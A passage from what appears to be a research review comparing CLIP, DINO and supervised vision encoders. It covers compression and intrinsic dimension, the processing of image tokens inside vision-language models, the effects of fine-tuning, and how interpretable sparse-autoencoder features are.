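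Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of images that were very similar in one encoder (above 0.8) but dissimilar in the other (below 0.5). Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to share a type of object or some written text, while pairs that were similar only in DINO shared colours or a visual style. To measure this difference, they made images that each contained a different letter or digit. The average similarity between these images was 0.88 in DINO and 0.71 in CLIP, so CLIP separated the symbols more clearly. For images of plain patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were 0.48 in DINO and 0.50 in CLIP. That difference is in the predicted direction but tiny, so the evidence that DINO keeps more low-level detail comes mainly from the pairs inspected by hand.

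They then built a VLM around each encoder, following the LLaVA-1.5 design, and tested each VLM on 20 sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with two language models, Vicuna and Qwen2.

| Type of question | CLIP + Vicuna | DINO + Vicuna | CLIP + Qwen2 | DINO + Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.2 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
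| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Reading text in images | 47.5 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| Average | 41.4 | 40.7 | 49.7 | 47.7 |

With Vicuna, CLIP led only on reading text, by 7.5 points. With Qwen2, that lead fell to 3.8 points, and CLIP also led by 3.9 points on general questions. The encoders were the same, so the change came from how well each language model could use them. A VLM's score is therefore an unreliable measure of how much information its encoder has kept.

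The form of language training mattered less. Using SigLIP's loss instead of CLIP's gave an average of 40.8%, and replacing CLIP's text encoder with a pretrained language model gave 40.5%, both slightly below the ordinary version. All of these encoders were trained on 10 million images, and the differences might change at the scale of the published models.

An earlier comparison, without such controls, suggested that language training causes a model to lose some information about position. In *Localization vs. Semantics*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2022) froze five published encoders and trained small prediction networks on top of them. Three of the encoders had learned from images and text (CLIP, OFA and FLAVA) and two from images alone (MAE and MoCo v3). The encoders trained with text were better at naming an object inside a given box (52% to 57% correct, against 48% to 50%) and at naming attributes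 such as colour and material.

MAE was the best of the five models at outlining objects, scoring 22.1 against CLIP's 15.6. Li and colleagues separated this task into its parts and found that CLIP was far better at identifying which categories were present, while MAE was better at locating objects. However, MoCo v3, the other image-only model, scored 17.0, below OFA's 19.4 and FLAVA's 17.2. The advantage in localisation therefore belongs mostly to MAE, whose training requires it to reconstruct missing patches in the right places, rather than to image-only models in general.

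CLIP can sort photographs into almost any set of named categories, but it may keep less information about position than MAE, which was trained only on ImageNet photographs. A model with many uses can also compress images heavily. A general encoder keeps the information that helps it meet its training objective, which may not include details such as the exact location of a crack.

The same holds within a single medical field. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two foundation models for prostate MRI scans on five tasks. One was trained to reconstruct hidden parts of scans, and its advantage over specialised models was largest on tasks such as correcting distortions. The other was trained to tell image patches apart using marked lesions, and its advantage was largest on outlining lesions and grading scans. Huang and colleagues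 report that the advantage was larger when fine-tuning changed the model's features less. This is a loose trend based on only five tasks per model, and the paper also describes one encoder as frozen during fine-tuning, which should have left its features unchanged.

### Counting dimensions across encoders

Unlike the studies discussed so far, *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) counted dimensions. It covered 33 encoders from 14 training methods, including DINO, DINOv2, CLIP and its relative EVA-CLIP. It avoided TwoNN because that method can fail badly on orderly data. On points spaced evenly along a coil, each point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so the ratio that TwoNN uses is close to 1 and the estimate grows towards infinity.

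Their alternative uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight segments that connects all the points without a loop. Write L for its total length and n for the number of points. For points spread over a d-dimensional shape,

L grows in proportion to n^((d − 1)/d)

When points lie on a line, adding more hardly lengthens the tree. On a flat surface, quadrupling the number of points doubles the tree's length. In 20 dimensions, the length grows almost as fast as the number of points. To estimate the dimension d, a researcher measures the tree's length L for samples of different sizes n, plots log L against log n, and calculates d = 1 ÷ (1 − slope). A slope of 0.9 gives 10 dimensions, and 0.95 gives 20.

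Linear classifiers tended to be more accurate when trained on the outputs of encoders with lower estimated dimension. The rank correlation between dimension and accuracy was about −0.8 on ImageNet and three other datasets. The dimension measured on ImageNet also predicted accuracy on other datasets, such as photographs of plant and animal species. Ansuini and colleagues had found a similar relationship in supervised convolutional networks. Low dimension therefore doesn't show that a model is narrow, because the most useful general encoders have it too.

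This result may not conflict with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that more compressed networks transferred worse, because the two studies measured different things. R² is high when images of the same ImageNet category lie close together, whatever the number of dimensions. Intrinsic dimension counts the ways in which images vary, whether or not those ways matter for recognising cars or birds. An encoder could drop variation that no task needs, such as camera noise, and get both a lower dimension and better accuracy. The 33 encoders also differ in size and training data, so the correlation may partly reflect those differences. None of them is a supervised classifier, so the comparison with specialised models remains open.

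*SeeSE3* (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of features computed from ScanNet, a collection of scans of indoor rooms. DUSt3R, MASt3R and MoGe are specialised in a different sense, in that they are built to recover the 3D shape of a scene. The Perception Encoder is another encoder trained with captions. The last column comes from an older method that also uses distances between neighbours.

| Model | Trained for | TwoNN | Maximum likelihood |
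|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | – | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| MoGe | 3D shape | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| DUSt3R | 3D shape | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| MASt3R | 3D shape | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| DINOv2, large | General use | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| DINOv2, base | General use | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| CLIP | General use | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| DINOv3 | General use | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| Perception Encoder | General use | 14.9 | 6.9 |

All three specialised models have fewer dimensions than any of the general encoders when measured with TwoNN. This is about the most direct published support for the compression claim, but it is weak. With the second method, MASt3R has about as many dimensions as the larger DINOv2, and the Perception Encoder drops from far above CLIP to below it. The models also differ in size and design, and their features come from different layers, each chosen because it did best on the paper's own test of 3D structure.

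Every model in the table has a higher estimate than the raw pixels, but Schulte and Rügamer proved that a network's layers can't raise the true intrinsic dimension. At least some of these estimates must therefore be wrong as measures of intrinsic dimension. They may mainly reflect which differences dominate the distances between images, as brightness did in Ansuini and colleagues' experiment with digits.

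Other measurements have similar problems. For example, *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) studies effective rank in CLIP and DINOv2, but its CLIP is a base-sized model trained on two billion captioned images, while its DINOv2 is a small model trained on 142 million images. No published study compares dimension across supervised, DINO and CLIP encoders with matched architecture and data. Such a study could start with Liu and colleagues' matched pair and add a supervised network trained on the same 10 million images, which would first need to be labelled.

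### Image tokens inside a VLM

In a full VLM, the language model passes the encoder's vectors, called image tokens, through dozens of further layers. Researchers often use similar-sounding terms to describe what happens to these tokens, but the claims require different tests.

| Image tokens are | if | A researcher can test this by |
|---|---|---|
| stable | later layers hardly change them | comparing layers, or swapping tokens between them |
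| redundant | many tokens carry the same information | removing some and checking the answer |
| ignored | the answer doesn't depend on information they carry | changing the image and checking the answer |
| compressed | they have few independent dimensions or keep little about the image | counting dimensions, or trying to recover details |

A perfect copy of the photograph, passed unchanged from layer to layer, would be completely stable and not compressed at all.

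*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal, 2026) tracked the entropy of the eigenvalues, the intrinsic dimension and the curvature through the layers of six VLMs from the LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Curvature is the angle between the change one layer makes to a token and the change the next layer makes. For example, if one layer moves a token along neuron 1 and the next moves it along neuron 2, the angle is 90 degrees.

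For image tokens, entropy, intrinsic dimension and curvature all levelled off after a short adjustment in the early layers, and intrinsic dimension fell before it settled. For text tokens, entropy fluctuated throughout, intrinsic dimension rose and fell repeatedly, and curvature was larger and less even.

A token could keep changing while its curvature stays constant, so Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the tokens themselves stay the same by swapping them between layers. They combined image tokens from an early layer with text tokens from a later one and let the model continue. The captions kept almost exactly the same meaning, however far apart the two layers were. When they combined early text tokens with later image tokens instead, the captions got worse as the gap between the layers grew.

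The image swap may have had little effect partly because the text tokens already contained the necessary image information. But the image tokens, though stable, were still in use at that depth, since deleting them was harmful. When the researchers removed all image tokens after a chosen layer, multiple-choice answers held up even with fairly early removal, but captions stayed close to the original only if the image tokens remained until late in the model. Asking the model to write out its reasoning first made it more dependent on the image tokens, because it had to use the image repeatedly.

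With further training, models that lost their image tokens partway through could learn to write nearly the same captions as before, unless the loss came very early. They recovered much less on questions about charts, where one misread number makes the answer wrong.

Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, found a rise in dimension where Ghosh and colleagues found a plateau. They compared two kinds of VLM: Cambrian, which has separate DINO and CLIP encoders, and EVE, a native model without separate encoders. They measured dimension as the number of principal components needed to account for 70% of the variance.

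In Cambrian, the dimension of the image tokens was low and flat through the early layers and rose from the middle of the network. In EVE, it began to rise much earlier, without a plateau. The dimension of the text tokens fell at first in Cambrian and then changed slowly, while in EVE it could peak partway through the network and then decline. The curves had similar shapes when Zhu and Wu set the threshold at 50%, 60% or 80%.

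The researchers suggest that Cambrian's encoders deliver an already compact image, which the language model reshapes late, while EVE's early layers have to do the work of an encoder. The results of adding noise to different layers were consistent with this. Noise in the early layers cut EVE's score on general questions from 52.3% to 29.9%, while noise in the later layers cut it to 38.6%. Cambrian's score fell from 75.9% to 67.0% with early noise and to 58.0% with late noise. But the noise was added to the hidden states as a whole, so the test doesn't isolate the image tokens, and the "late" range covered about twice as many layers as the "early" one.

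The two studies used different models and different formulas, and the formula affects what each study can detect. Ghosh and colleagues calculate entropy without subtracting the average token. If all the image tokens share one large component, that component dominates the result and can hide an expansion in the remaining directions. Zhu and Wu do subtract the average, so their count of components wouldn't miss an expansion for this reason, though it has a different weakness as a measure of dimension. They also acknowledge that Cambrian and EVE differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison. Neither study included a specialised vision model, so the curves show how compression varies with depth inside general systems but can't show whether those systems compress less than specialised ones.

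*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering that question by comparing a SigLIP encoder before and after it was trained further as part of LLaVA-OneVision, a VLM. The original encoder did better on all six tests of perception, which included outlining objects and matching points between two photographs. On one test of outlining named objects, it scored 59.1, compared with 51.1 for the retrained version. Training the encoder to help answer any question had made some visual detail harder to extract.

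Part of the loss may have occurred in the connector, since the researchers measured the retrained encoder's output after it had passed through the connector. Scores then partly recovered inside the language model. The best of its internal image vectors scored 54.6 on the same test and beat the original SigLIP on three of the six tests. The language model can't have added information about the photograph that the connector's output lacked. It must have rearranged the existing information into a form that simple tests could use, so the low scores at its input were partly due to how the information was arranged rather than to missing information. Choosing the best vector from all layers also inflates the language model's scores.

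Performance on outlining peaked around the middle of the language model and then dropped steeply. Even where the information survived, the model didn't always use it. Liu, Kamath and colleagues found that for a third of the art-style questions in one benchmark, the model's internal vectors contained the correct answer but its reply did not, so compression had not removed that information.

### Narrowing a general model

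Many specialised models are general models fine-tuned on a narrow task, so it matters how fine-tuning affects image compression. In *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*, Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied this in Molmo, a VLM with a CLIP encoder. They first examined redundancy in the original model, using artificial images of 1 to 200 coloured shapes on a white background.

A small trained network could estimate how many shapes the whole picture contained from nearly any single image token, so by that test the count was highly redundant. But when the researchers randomly deleted half of the image tokens, Molmo's accuracy at counting fell by about half, and with three quarters deleted it was close to zero. Molmo could still list the colours and shapes present when 99% of the tokens were gone. So information can be redundant in that a researcher could read it anywhere, even though the model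 uses it only from particular places. It's also possible that a single token reveals the count only roughly, through how crowded the picture is.

Hannan and colleagues measured how varied the tokens were in several ways, including stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. For squared values of 4, 4, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. It is calculated from one picture's tokens at one layer, so a low value means that those tokens resemble one another, not that different pictures do. If every token held the same summary of the picture, the stable rank would be 1, even if the summaries of different pictures varied in hundreds of dimensions.

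Hannan and colleagues then fine-tuned Molmo on two visual tasks, locating an object described in words and answering questions about spatial relations between objects, with three datasets for each. Training to locate objects lowered the rank of the image tokens in the early layers and kept it below the original in later layers, while a few late tokens became more prominent. Training on spatial relations raised the stable rank in the early layers. Both tasks are narrow compared with everything Molmo can do, yet they changed this form of compression in opposite directions. Hannan and colleagues suggest that this was due to the form of the answers, since spatial questions are answered in ordinary language, like most of Molmo's earlier training, and object-location tasks aren't.

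In both cases, fine-tuning changed the main directions of the text tokens far more than those of the image tokens. So a VLM can specialise mostly by changing how it processes the question.

It can also specialise by relying less on the image. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Expertise*, studied versions of Qwen2.5-VL that other developers had fine-tuned on biomedical images, food or satellite pictures. For the same input, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and described the difference as

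shift for image x = μ + ν(x)

Here μ is the same for every image, while ν(x) varies with the image and averages zero. Zeng and colleagues estimated μ by giving both models blank images or random noise. The shift was about as large with noise (0.282, relative to the size of the activations) as with the right photograph (0.265), so most of it didn't depend on what the image contained. They argue that answers in a narrow domain use a small vocabulary, so a constant push towards that vocabulary lowers the error on every training example, and that learning to see finer detail is harder.

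If a fine-tuned model relies on a default answer, the wrong image should raise its error less. On general questions, swapping in another image from the same domain raised the original model's error by 1.05 and the biomedical model's by 0.73. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so these increases divide that probability by about 2.9 and 2.1 respectively. On these questions, the fine-tuned models were less sensitive than the original in all three domains and to every kind of altered image. On questions from their own domain, the results were mixed, and the satellite model was more sensitive to a swapped image than the original. Narrow training therefore made these models less sensitive to images mainly on questions outside their speciality.

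The biomedical model's accuracy on a general test of visual understanding had fallen from 55.0% to 34.7%, and subtracting 60% of the constant shift while the model was running raised it to 45.7%. Subtracting 120% reduced it to 3.0%. Shifts taken from the other two domains lowered accuracy, and random ones gave no reliable improvement. This is good evidence that the shift caused part of the decline in Qwen2.5-VL. The same step recovered 46% of the lost accuracy in LLaVA-NeXT but only 2% in Llama 3.2. Fine-tuning had hardly changed either model's sensitivity to wrong images.

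Adding the same vector to every representation doesn't compress them. It moves all the points without changing the distance between any two, so the participation ratio and the TwoNN estimate stay the same. A fine-tuned VLM could give answers that don't depend on the scan while its activations still encoded every detail of it. The rest of the shift, ν(x), could change the dimension, but Zeng and colleagues didn't measure that.

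The shift is also avoidable. Mixing equal amounts of general and biomedical training data reduced the loss of sensitivity only from 0.32 to 0.25. Adding a penalty on the average shift during training made that shift 20 to 64 times smaller and lowered the model's error on general questions.

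## Are the features of supervised classifiers easier to understand?

A specialised model could be easier to inspect than a general one without being more modular or more compressed, if people could recognise what its features respond to. Colin and colleagues tested six vision transformers and found that people understood the features of a supervised ViT-Base better than those of four foundation models of the same size. This is the most direct evidence that specialised training makes a vision model easier to understand, but much of it comes from a single supervised network.

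### Pointing at features and describing them

The six models were two supervised ViTs (ViT-Small and ViT-Base) and the Base versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. For each model, Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on patch vectors of ImageNet photographs, taken from the end of the network. Each SAE represented a patch with 38 active features from a dictionary of 3,840 for ViT-Small and 7,680 for the others.

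They then looked for features that mattered for recognising objects. For each model, they trained a linear classifier on ImageNet, took one photograph from each of 559 broad classes, and picked the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction for each photograph. They left out features active on more than 10% of patches. The same feature could come up for several photographs, so the number of different features ranged from 545 in CLIP to 1,305 in the supervised ViT-Base.

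For each feature, participants saw an artificial image and nine photographs that strongly activated it, along with heatmaps of the regions responsible. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. In the describing task, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The score for a click depends on p, the share of the photograph with lower activation than the clicked spot. Write m for the same share at a spot with average activation. Then

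score = 0.5 × p ÷ m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) ÷ (1 − m), otherwise

If m is 0.7, a click at p = 0.7 scores 0.5, a click at 0.85 scores 0.75, and a click at 0.35 scores 0.25. Random clicks would average 0.75 − m/2, or 0.40 in this example, rather than 0.5, although the paper calls the scale "chance-anchored". A few hot spots raise the average activation and therefore m, so random clicks score lower on concentrated features than on diffuse ones. This puts models with concentrated features at a disadvantage, but they were the ones that did well.

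The descriptions received two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, measured by a CLIP model, between a description and small crops around the feature's peak in the nine photographs. Mismatched descriptions and crops have an average similarity of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity, measured by a language encoder, between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

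The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The table gives the median scores. Localizability, the score for clicks, is out of 100.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-Base | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Supervised ViT-Small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
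| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-Base scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility are small, but the scale is also narrow. The gap between ViT-Base and SigLIP is about a quarter of ViT-Base's margin over mismatched pairs. The result doesn't seem to depend on using CLIP as the judge. When Colin and colleagues replaced CLIP with each of six other image-text models, the supervised ViT-Base still scored above the four foundation models and SigLIP still came last.

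People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what the features were.

### Concentrated features and broad categories

Training on language can't be the whole cause of the gap, because DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained without captions and each scored almost the same on localizability as one of the caption-trained encoders. The foundation models also differ from one another by up to 8.7 points, more than the 6.3-point gap between the supervised ViT-Base and the best foundation model.

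Colin and colleagues found that the models with more concentrated features were the easier ones to understand. They measured this property, which they call locality, by applying the Hoyer formula to each feature's heatmaps. For a heatmap of n pixels,

H = (√n − sum of the values ÷ √(sum of the squared values)) ÷ (√n − 1)

With four pixels, values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give H = 0, values of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 0.59, and values of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give 1. Across the six models, average locality correlated with localizability (ρ = 0.91), plausibility (ρ = 0.99) and agreement (ρ = 0.82). People can more easily identify what matters in a feature that covers a dog's ear than in one that covers half the lawn.

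The formula ignores position. Two active pixels give 0.59 whether they are neighbours or in opposite corners, so a high score means that few pixels are active, not that they are close together. To check for grouping, the researchers measured how well each heatmap compressed as an image file, since scattered spots compress badly. This measure correlated with agreement between descriptions (−0.88), but not significantly with the other two scores.

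The other predictor was agreement with human judgements about coarse similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On the THINGS dataset, this agreement correlated with the three scores at 0.84 to 0.85. On a second dataset, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as which of two butterflies looks more like a third, did not predict any of the scores.

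Benchmark accuracy didn't predict interpretability either, but six models are too few to show that the two are unrelated. With six pairs of numbers, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant. ImageNet accuracy correlated at −0.48 with localizability, and accuracy at outlining objects correlated at −0.77 with plausibility, so a real trade-off could have gone undetected. The small sample also weakens the positive findings. The researchers compared each score with eleven properties of the models, and with so many comparisons, a result like the THINGS one (p of about 0.03) can be expected now and then by chance. The link between locality and plausibility (p below 0.001) is much harder to attribute to chance.

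### What rests on one supervised model

The supervised ViT-Small scored 80.3 on localizability, about level with CLIP and DINOv3. It is a smaller network, so the fair comparison with those models is ViT-Base. However, the two supervised models are 5.7 points apart, nearly as far as ViT-Base is from CLIP. With only one supervised network at the Base size, nobody can tell how much of ViT-Base's lead comes from supervised training and how much from that particular network.

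The lead also depends on how the researchers made the heatmaps. When they rescored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-Base fell to 73.8, DINOv3 to 72.4 and CLIP to 72.2. ViT-Small fell to 69.2, below both DINOv3 and CLIP. ViT-Base still came first, but its lead shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4.

Colin and colleagues state that their supervised models came from timm, a public library of pretrained networks, but name neither the checkpoints nor their training data. Developers have trained many supervised ViTs on far more than ImageNet's 1,000 categories before fine-tuning them on ImageNet. If the study used any of these, its "specialised" models had broader training than that label suggests.

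The choice of features may favour the supervised models too. The photographs and the SAEs' training data came from ImageNet, and the researchers picked features for their contribution to ImageNet predictions. A supervised ViT's training shapes its last layer to make those predictions. CLIP also learned to match images with captions about places, styles and written words, so its most useful features for separating 1,000 object categories may not be its clearest ones. Repeating the study on satellite pictures or street scenes, with features chosen for tasks that none of the six models had trained on, would show whether the advantage is general.

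### An older comparison and its correction

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found no practically relevant differences in interpretability between nine models. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. With real photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

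The nine models included a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, and CLIP versions of both trained on 400 million captioned images. Comparing each network with its CLIP version, which has the same basic architecture, gives no support to the idea that narrower training makes units easier to understand. Both results could still be right, because Zimmermann and colleagues tested individual neurons and channels drawn at random from many layers, while Colin and colleagues tested SAE features from the end of each network.

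In the older task, participants could also choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. If all the weakly activating examples showed corn, for example, they could pick the new photograph without corn. To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues repeated the task for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

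In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order. As a share of the maximum possible gain over baseline, however, which is 40 points for ResNet-50 and about 46 for ViT-B/32, both come to roughly 57%. The correction therefore removes ResNet-50's lead but doesn't put ViT-B/32 clearly ahead. The comparison with CLIP remains unsettled because the control experiment didn't include the CLIP versions.

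### How many features are active

Recruiting people is expensive, so most comparisons between encoders use statistics of their SAEs, such as the number of features active per patch. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs with 49,152 features each for every layer of a CLIP and a DINO encoder. The table shows the average number of active features at four of the twelve layers and, in brackets, the share of variance that the SAE reproduced. For CLIP, it includes SAEs trained on all the vectors and others trained only on image patches, without the classification token.

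| Layer | CLIP, all vectors | CLIP, patches only | DINO, all vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 1,954 (98%) | 966 (99%) | 1,001 (98%) |
| 7th | 1,718 (98%) | 1,007 (99%) | 962 (99%) |
| 10th | 1,534 (98%) | 855 (99%) | 1,105 (99%) |
| 12th | 1,405 (98%) | 829 (99%) | 1,085 (99%) |

With SAEs trained on all vectors, CLIP looks less sparse than DINO, by a factor of almost two at the sixth layer. With SAEs trained only on patches, CLIP looks as sparse as DINO or sparser. The columns use the same CLIP model and differ only in how the SAE was trained, including the strength of its sparsity penalty. The effect is larger at the eleventh layer, where one SAE for CLIP used 1,293 features per vector and reproduced 98% of the variance, while another used 89 and reproduced 72%.

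Patch size also affects the number of features per patch. SAEs for the language model GPT-2 use roughly 12 to 74 features per token, far fewer than SAEs for CLIP use per patch. But this version of CLIP cuts an image into patches 32 pixels wide, which gives only about 50 vectors per image, while GPT-2 has up to 1,024 tokens. Joseph and colleagues point out that dividing 500 features per patch by this twentyfold difference gives 25, well within the range for language. A 32-pixel patch covers four times the area of a 16-pixel one and usually contains more to describe.

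Colin and colleagues fixed the number of active features at 38 per patch, which allows a comparison with a supervised model. Their SAEs reproduced 72% of the variance in the supervised ViT-Base, 73% in CLIP, 80% in DINOv2, 82% in DINOv3 and 90% in SigLIP. If supervised training compressed patch representations into fewer features, the supervised model should have been the easiest to reproduce, but it was the hardest. This is weak evidence against the compression claim, because an SAE can also score well by reproducing a few strong directions that hold most of the variance, and because DINOv2 had smaller patches, and more of them, than the other models.

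Another comparison points the other way. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on whole-image vectors from DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet trained only on ImageNet. It found the ResNet's vectors trivially easy to reproduce and concluded that the ResNet's features are highly specific to ImageNet. But it measured raw squared error, which is lower for a network with small activations, and the ResNet differs from the other two in architecture as well as training. The paper's classification results fit this conclusion better. Replacing the original vectors with SAE features raised ImageNet accuracy for DINOv2 and CLIP but lowered it from 80.1% to 78.3% for the ResNet. The ResNet's accuracy on pencil sketches also fell, from 28.8% to 25.4%.

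### Whose similarity counts

The usual automatic test of whether a feature has a single meaning is the monosemanticity score, which Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It asks how alike the images that activate a feature are, according to a separate encoder that acts as judge. Scale the feature's activations to run from 0 to 1, and give each pair of images a weight equal to the product of their two activations. The score is the weighted average similarity:

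score = sum of (weight × similarity) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose two photographs of parrots activate a feature fully and a photograph of a ruler activates it at 0.1. If the parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.2 each to the ruler photograph, the score is 0.84 ÷ 1.2 = 0.70.

People largely agree with the score when it differs clearly between two features. When people were asked which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, their answers matched the score 94% of the time if the scores were 0.8 to 0.9 apart, but only 56% of the time if they were less than 0.1 apart.

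Scores are hard to compare across models because their scale depends on which model is the judge. Pach and colleagues found that ordinary CLIP neurons averaged 0.01 when DINOv2 was the judge and 0.48 when a smaller CLIP model was. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) explain the difference in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. CLIP's vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so two randomly chosen images have an average similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.07 in DINOv3. If each model is its own judge, CLIP's features will look the most coherent whatever they respond to.

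In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the scores depended on which model was used to score the features. When each model was used to score its own features, those from VideoMAE, a video model, scored about 0.97 and those from DINOv2 scored 0.32 to 0.37. When CLIP was used instead, all of them scored about 0.68.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no judge: the number of SAE features that two images both activate, divided by the number that at least one of them activates. If one image activates "wings, beak, feathers" and another activates "wings, beak, grass", they share two of four features and score 0.5. By this measure, the gaps between DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, another caption-trained model, were considerably smaller, although CLIP still came first in 13 of 18 configurations.

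The one comparison of this kind that includes a supervised ViT has the same problem. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three types of SAE on a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with three sets of images. The supervised ViT had the highest monosemanticity score in all nine combinations of SAE type and image set. But each model was scored using a different one (the ViT using SigLIP, DINOv2 using the ViT, and SigLIP using DINOv2), so the ranking could reflect the models used for scoring. Their score also divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights, so a rarely active feature scores near zero however alike its images are.

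Chiaburu and colleagues tested the same features without human participants and got nearly the opposite of the supervised advantage that Colin and colleagues had found with them. A captioning model described each cell of a four-by-four grid laid over an image. A language model used the captions to guess what the feature responded to, then used that guess to predict the feature's activation in other images. Of the three models, the supervised ViT had the lowest correlation between predicted and real activations in six combinations, the second highest in two and the highest in one. This method loses whatever the captions leave out, and Chiaburu and colleagues checked it against people on only two features.

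The design of the SAE affects the monosemanticity score too. For CLIP, Pach and colleagues found that allowing fewer active features raised the score but worsened the reconstruction, and that an SAE with a nested dictionary often scored higher than an ordinary one. With the same judge and the same kind of SAE, the final layers of CLIP and SigLIP both averaged about 0.62. In the human study, CLIP's features scored eight points higher than SigLIP's on localizability, so the two tests probably measure different things, although they also used different versions of both encoders.

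### Confined, single-minded, separable

A result about "local" features is not necessarily a result about modules, and even within an image, "local" has more than one sense. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) connected different encoders to a language model and checked whether the image vector that most strongly activated a concept such as "cat" came from a patch on the cat. It did 93% of the time with DINOv2 but only 20% with CLIP. Yet people located CLIP's features better than DINOv2's.

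The two findings can both hold because attention moves information between patches. In CLIP, a vector from a background patch may encode that there is a cat elsewhere in the picture. Kravets and colleagues would count that as a miss. Colin and colleagues used heatmaps made by covering parts of the photograph and seeing how the feature responds, so their heatmaps would highlight the cat itself, wherever the network stores the information.

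A feature that is active in only one small region of an image can still have several meanings. For example, a neuron that responds to both wheels and clock faces is polysemantic. A neuron that responds only to fog has a single meaning, even though it may be active across the whole image.

Neither property makes a network's functions separable, since two functions can rely on the same clear feature. Conversely, a network might estimate distance with a hundred diffuse features that nobody can describe and that it uses for nothing else. Ablating all of them would remove only its ability to estimate distance, so they would form a module despite being hard to understand.

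Colin and colleagues measured how well people understand features and how concentrated those features are in the image. They didn't ablate features to see which abilities failed, so their supervised ViT-Base could have features that are easier to understand than DINOv2's and still be just as entangled.

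## Specialised heads, circuits and features inside vision-language models

Researchers have found many parts of vision-language models that each do one job, from large groups of components down to single features. This is at odds with the idea that specialised vision models are more modular than general ones, which implies that broad multimodal systems should have few such parts.

Most of these findings show only that a component is selective for one task, or that removing it harms one ability more than others. A double dissociation would be stronger evidence, but few of the studies come close to showing one.

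### Circuits for pictures and circuits for text

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that suffices for a given behaviour. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared circuits in three VLMs (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) on five tasks, each with a picture version and a text version. In the counting task, the model received either a picture of objects or a list such as "car flower banana", and had to count the bananas. The other tasks were arithmetic, naming an object's colour from its position, recalling facts about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene.

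The researchers used activation patching to find the important components. For example, they might run the model on a picture of three bananas and on a picture of five, recording its activations on the second. They then rerun the first picture with one component's activation replaced by its recorded value. If the model's preference for "three" over "five" shrinks, that component carried information about the number. They measure this preference by the logit difference, which is the gap between the two answers' scores before the model converts scores into probabilities.

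A component here is one attention head or one neuron at one position in the prompt, and there are far too many to patch individually. Nikankin and colleagues therefore estimated each effect:

estimated effect = | (activation with five bananas − activation with three) × gradient |

The gradient is how fast the logit difference changes with the activation. If a neuron's activation is 2 with three bananas and 5 with five, and the gradient is −0.4, the estimate is (2 − 5) × (−0.4) = 1.2. The researchers averaged the gradient over five blends of the two inputs to make the estimate more reliable.

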